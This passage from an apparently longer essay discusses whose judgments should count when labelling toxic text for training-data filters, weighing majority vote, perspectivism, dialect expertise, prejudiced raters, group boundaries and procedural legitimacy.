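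One disagreement can also cause another. When Schouten and colleagues sorted their raters' disagreements, they put those that followed directly from an earlier one in a separate category. For example, if two people disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic, they will probably disagree about whether it is toxic, even if they have identical standards.

*Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) argues that people construct the "correct" labels in a dataset rather than discover them. A label can still be wrong, just as a chess move can be illegal even though people invented the rules.

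Some philosophers hold that moral standards can be true or false. On their view, a person who finds "I don't like black doctors" acceptable is wrong. But a developer would still need a way to identify people with reliable moral judgment, and those who disagree about the comment would probably also disagree about whose judgment is reliable.

### Most readers

Dataset builders who use a majority vote adopt the first answer, often without defending it. Its best defence is that it treats people equally and doesn't require the developer to decide whose opinion is worth more. It also suits a definition of toxicity based on how people are likely to react.

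If there is a right answer, Condorcet's jury theorem offers another defence. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of a panel of 25 will then be right about 98% of the time. But if each rater has only a 40% chance, perhaps because most of them misread the dialect, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time, and adding raters will lower that figure further.

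The majority opinion among raters may also differ from that among readers. Fleisig and colleagues note that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young compared with the US population. Many projects don't limit how many texts one person can rate, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset.

Better recruitment could fix both problems, but it would not answer a more basic objection. Fleisig and colleagues argue that people differ in how much they know about a given text and in how much a model's behavior affects them. A representative sample of Americans would still include few people who could tell whether a remark in a minority dialect was friendly.

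### The people a text targets

In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) advise developers to consider which communities their models will affect most, and which would be harmed most by being left out of the rater pool. They say there is no single correct way to assemble a pool. Sap and colleagues go further and urge researchers to develop technology that shifts power to the targets of oppression.

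One argument for counting the judgments of people targeted by abuse is that they are the ones harmed by mistakes. Another is that they may recognise abuse that others miss. Denton and colleagues cite survey evidence that women experience more online sexual harassment than men, and that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to call it abuse.

Suvarna and colleagues found that people outside a targeted group called posts toxic more often than its members did. Giving members more say in filtering could therefore keep more of the discussion about their group.

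Being a target does not by itself justify extra weight. Politicians are the targets of much angry writing, and few people would let them decide which criticism a filter removes. Denton and colleagues avoid this problem by giving priority to marginalised communities, but the developer then has to decide which communities those are. This approach also leaves open whose judgments should count for texts that target nobody, such as a post about dinner plans.

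Goyal and colleagues report that models trained on small datasets from African American or LGBTQ raters can perform better than models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned raters. This suggests that a developer may not need huge numbers of ratings from each group. The result cannot show that those raters should have the final say, because measuring a model's performance requires using someone's labels as the standard.

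### People who know the dialect or context

Denton and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise, comparable to a doctor's training. They cite a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Interpreting the images required knowledge of local language and gang activity. They also point out that such experience doesn't always correspond to a demographic group. In Zeerak Waseem's research on hate speech, the people with useful experience were feminist and antiracist activists.

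This answer works well when the problem is that raters misread a remark. If most raters think a harmless remark in African American English (AAE) is an insult, people who know the dialect can correct them. A developer could test raters for that knowledge instead of recruiting them by race.

It works less well when people disagree about standards, since knowing what a sentence means doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much rudeness a corpus should contain. Even AAE speakers hardly agreed on which AAE texts a language model should be allowed to generate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports that Waseem's experts had low agreement among themselves, as did the amateurs. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that experts and crowd workers are prone to similar biases.

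A developer could therefore divide the work. People who know the dialect would explain what a text means, and a broader group would read the explanation and judge whether the text is acceptable. This would be slow, but it would limit the experts' authority to the questions they can answer better than other people.

### A published standard

The fourth answer is prescriptive labelling, in which raters apply the developer's rulebook. Denton and colleagues accept that this can be appropriate when a dataset is meant to represent a platform's policy. With a written rulebook, outsiders can see what the developer considers toxic, criticise specific rules, and know who is responsible for the decision.

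A site's policy governs people who chose to use the site, but a training-data filter applies a developer's standard to pages whose authors may never have heard of that developer.

Publishing the standard also does not ensure that the labels follow it. Denton and colleagues describe crowd workers who try to guess what the client wants instead of asking about an ambiguous case. Those workers have good reason to be cautious, since 94% of crowd workers in one survey reported that their work had been rejected or gone unpaid. Their labels may reflect a guess about the developer's views, and a reader could not tell this from the rulebook or from the workers' own opinions.

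### No single group

The fifth answer is perspectivism, the view that datasets and models should keep raters' separate judgments. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes its aim as preserving every rating so that minority perspectives are not suppressed. The practical case for keeping ratings separate is strong, because the choice of aggregation rule stays open.

But separate ratings are not enough to determine which texts a filter should remove. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, complain that its supporters often avoid saying whose views should take priority. They also cite a finding that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels.

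Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, makes three more fundamental criticisms:

- **Truth:** perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A rater's honest reaction is evidence about the rater, and an honest reaction can still misinterpret the text.
- **Discrimination:** perspectivism makes discrimination "visible, measurable and computable" without fighting it.
- **Labour:** it leaves the work itself unchanged. Rating is still repetitive, badly paid and sometimes distressing, and some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from tiredness.

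The first criticism applies to anyone who treats every reading of a text as correct, which perspectivists do not have to do. Pérez Navarro argues in *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality?* (2022) that even relativists do not have to accept that all views are equally valid. Declaring them equally valid would require a neutral position from which to compare them, and relativists deny that such a position exists. A perspectivist can keep a rating as a record of someone's judgment and still think the judgment is wrong.

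Valette is right that measuring discrimination does not stop it, but developers will have trouble stopping discrimination they never measure. The labour criticism is harder to answer, because a tired worker's answer does not become a considered opinion just because it is kept separate.

Valette would replace quick ratings with slower, better-paid interpretation of texts in context. For example, researchers could collect all the tweets of someone known for hateful posts, instead of only the explicitly hateful ones. This would give raters more context and spare them constant exposure to abuse. But someone must first decide that the author is hateful, so the question of whose judgments should count remains.

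### Is toxicity an essentially contested concept?

Gallie's examples of essentially contested concepts include art, democracy and social justice. People argue endlessly about the proper use of these words, and they offer real reasons and evidence even though no argument could settle the dispute. Gallie sets seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested, and toxicity meets only some of them.

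| Gallie's condition | Does toxicity meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with value | Partly: it names a failing, but the opposite, a civil discussion, is an achievement |
| The thing it describes has several parts | Yes: insults, threats, swearing and attacks on identity |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: raters who agree that a comment is toxic often give different reasons |
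| Its use can change in unpredictable ways | Yes: groups reclaim slurs and people invent new insults |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use | Rarely in rating work, where people usually don't see one another's answers |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses helps to develop what that example achieved | Doubtful: a filter applies one use, and few people know about it |

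The sixth condition separates a contested concept from a confused one. Gallie imagines teams competing to be the best at bowling, some relying on speed and others on direction. They count as rivals because they all admire and imitate the same earlier team. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, gives a real example from medicine, where two camps disagree about professionalism but both trace their views to the physician William Osler.

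Toxicity raters have no obvious equivalent. One may be judging manners and another racism, so they may be answering different questions. If so, the developer should ask about swearing and prejudice separately, since conservative raters in the study by Sap and colleagues were stricter about swearing and more lenient about prejudice. That would remove some apparent disagreement without deciding whose judgment counts.

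People would still disagree about what counts as prejudice or disrespect, and those concepts may fit Gallie's account better. Gallie argues that people who recognise a concept as essentially contested should accept that rival uses have lasting value as criticism of their own. This is a good reason to keep minority ratings.

Some uses can still be better than others. In Gallie's bowling example, a wavering supporter sees a performance that brings out the merits of another team's style and switches sides. Gallie considers such a change rational, even though the same performance wouldn't convince everyone. Developers can still choose, because Gallie accepts that people often have to take a side.

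### When is overruling a rater unjust?

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes how people are wronged as sources of knowledge when a listener's prejudice leads the listener to give them too little credibility. Its main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The all-white jury does not believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite evidence that the attacker was left-handed and that Robinson could not have caused the injuries because his left arm is disabled.

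Fricker does not count an innocent mistake as testimonial injustice. She imagines a philosopher who mistakes an ethicist for a medical researcher and therefore gives too little credit to his opinion on ethics. Her judgment would be the same even if the mistake came from a careless web search.

By this definition, a Black rater doesn't suffer testimonial injustice simply by being outvoted, because everyone gets one vote and nobody has judged the rater less credible. Dawid and Skene's method does give less weight to raters who often disagree with others, but it bases that weight on their answers rather than their identity. A developer who applies it in good faith to ratings of a dialect that most raters misunderstand has made a serious mistake, but hasn't necessarily committed testimonial injustice.

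A developer who dismisses Black raters' judgments about racism as biased, while treating white raters as neutral, comes closer to Fricker's case. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews in which people who build machine-learning systems could not tell minority opinions from noise. They think such people confuse statistical bias, meaning distance from the average, with prejudice. If a rater who disagrees with the others knows more than they do, the average may be the prejudiced result.

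Fricker argues that listeners should match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that the speaker is right, rather than divide it fairly like wealth or health care, so her argument does not support giving everyone equal weight. It does support believing AAE speakers about what AAE means. It applies much less to differing standards, because a rater who thinks swearing is acceptable is not offering knowledge that others have failed to credit. If a developer ignores that rater, the rater's complaint would be about having no say.

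### The objection from prejudice

A dataset that preserves disagreement also preserves racist judgments. Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts more leniently. If developers should respect minority opinions, it is not obvious why they should ignore these raters.

The choice of whose judgments to count can change what a filter removes. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters hold racist beliefs, and that 20% of them call an anti-Black post toxic, compared with 80% of the others. Overall, 62% of the raters call the post toxic, so a filter with a 70% cut-off keeps it. If the 30 raters are excluded, 80% of those remaining call it toxic, and the filter removes it.

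#### Record without endorsing

Perspectivists can reply that recording an opinion does not endorse it. A survey about racism does not promote racism, and researchers could not have discovered the correlation if they had deleted the prejudiced answers. This is a good reason to keep the ratings in a dataset, but not to use them in a filter, because a scorer that learns the 62% share will tend to keep similar posts. Someone else could also use the published ratings to deliberately build a scorer that tolerates racism.

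#### Weight by stake or knowledge

A developer could instead give Black raters more weight on posts about Black people. In the study by Sap and colleagues, this would help only a little, because the averages of Black and white raters differed much less than the averages of raters with different beliefs. Weighting raters by knowledge may not help, since someone can understand a racist post perfectly and still approve of it. In the invented example, halving the weight of the 30 raters would raise the share only to 69%, and the filter would still keep the post.

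#### Exclude on stated grounds

Excluding prejudiced raters is more effective, but the developer needs a defensible way to identify them. Sap and colleagues report that some dataset builders chose crowd workers for their liberal views. Researchers still found bias against AAE in some of the datasets that used detailed definitions or selected raters this way. Choosing liberal raters would also make the pool more lenient about swearing, which is unrelated to racism.

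A questionnaire would be more precise. Sap and colleagues used items from the Modern Racism Scale, which covers resentment towards racial minorities and denial of racial inequality. But raters could guess the acceptable answers, and some would object that the questionnaire penalises political opinions.

The developer could also include a few comments on which it will not accept disagreement, and exclude raters who don't call them toxic. Fleisig and colleagues recommend a similar use of clear-cut examples to detect careless work. This test is the easiest of the three to defend because it excludes people based on how they rate, and anyone can challenge the published examples. However, a developer that uses it has set a standard and can no longer claim to represent everyone.

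Asking raters for their reasons would help a developer decide more accurately which raters to exclude. One person may call "I don't like black doctors" harmless because they agree with it, and another because they think only direct insults are toxic. The developer might exclude the first and keep the second. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) argues for modelling such explanations along with the labels, but notes that few datasets contain both disagreement and each rater's own reasons.

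### Choosing the groups

A developer who gives groups a say must choose the groups, and that choice can determine the result. In the earlier invented example, a filter that weighted groups A and B equally and used a 40% cut-off removed the veiled insult to B and kept the harmless remark in B's dialect.

Suppose the developer then divides A into four regional groups, each with the same vote shares as A. If each of the five groups gets equal weight, the overall shares return to those of the original 80:20 pool, 42% for the remark and 34% for the insult. The filter now removes the remark and keeps the insult, although no one's vote has changed.

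Political theorists call a similar difficulty the boundary problem. People cannot vote on who may vote without first deciding who takes part in that vote. A developer cannot avoid the problem but can choose groups for reasons relevant to the decision. For a remark in a dialect, for example, the developer could group people by whether they know the dialect rather than by where they live, which may not be relevant. The developer can also publish the results under several reasonable groupings to show which removals depend on the choice of groups.

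Members of a group also disagree. If 60% of a group finds a text acceptable, one randomly chosen member will contradict the group's majority 40% of the time. Treating that person as the group's representative would replace a majority's error with an individual's opinion. Asking many members and keeping the split in their ratings is better but expensive, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that repeated requests for ratings can burden minority groups without giving them a better service.

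These objections weaken the claim that a group has one view for a developer to discover. But the make-up of the rater pool can still matter, since a group can be divided about a text and yet judge it very differently from everyone else.

### Legitimacy without consensus

Some rules are legitimate even though people who live under them disagree with them. Fleisig and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Edenberg and the privacy-law researcher Alexandra Wood, who write that free societies "find fair terms of social cooperation without requiring everyone to agree". Neither "fair terms" nor "cooperation" has an established meaning for training-data filters, but consent, public disclosure and a right to contest the filters are plausible requirements.

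#### Consent

Consent is the weakest of the three. Raters can agree to do the work, and customers can agree to use a model, but neither can consent for the people whose writing the filter removes. Asking everyone who wrote those billions of pages for permission would be impractical. Even if one writer agreed, the filter could also affect other people who write in the same dialect.

#### Publicity

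A more practical option is for developers to publish the definition of toxicity, the make-up of the rater pool, the rule for combining ratings, and the cut-off. Fleisig and colleagues argue that explicit decisions are easier to contest than boundaries that emerge from averaging opinions. Publishing the removed documents, as the Portuguese-language Tucano project did, would let people check what the rules remove in practice, but it would also make a large collection of abuse easier to find.

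Publishing a decision does not by itself give anyone the power to change it. A company could publish a discriminatory rule and ignore every complaint about it.

#### A right to contest

A right to contest would require the developer to accept challenges, give reasons and change the filter when a challenge succeeds. Social network users can appeal to restore a single post, but restoring a single page to a training corpus would barely change a model. Challenges to filters would therefore have to concern patterns, such as the mistaken removal of text in African American English. Advocacy groups or researchers could bring them, using a sample of removed text.

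A successful challenge would usually benefit only the next model, because the current one has already been trained. The developer should not be the only judge of its own filter. An independent panel would be better, although someone would have to choose its members, and they too would disagree. Unlike an ordinary rater pool, the panel would hear arguments and explain its decisions, so later critics could respond to its reasons.

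#### Fair procedures and unfair results

Munir and colleagues use two Sanskrit terms for different ideas of justice. *Niti* is fairness through standard rules and consistent institutions, while *nyaya* gives priority to removing clear injustices from people's lives. They argue that data labelling relies too heavily on *niti*.

A developer could publish a rule, apply it consistently and hear every appeal, but still remove text in African American English at several times the overall rate, as C4's word list did. The developer therefore needs to check the filter's results as well as follow a fair procedure. Before filtering, the developer could set a limit on how much the rate of mistaken removals can differ between dialects, then ask people who know each dialect to judge whether a sample of the removed text was removed by mistake. If the difference exceeded the limit, the developer would have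 to revise the filter before training the model.
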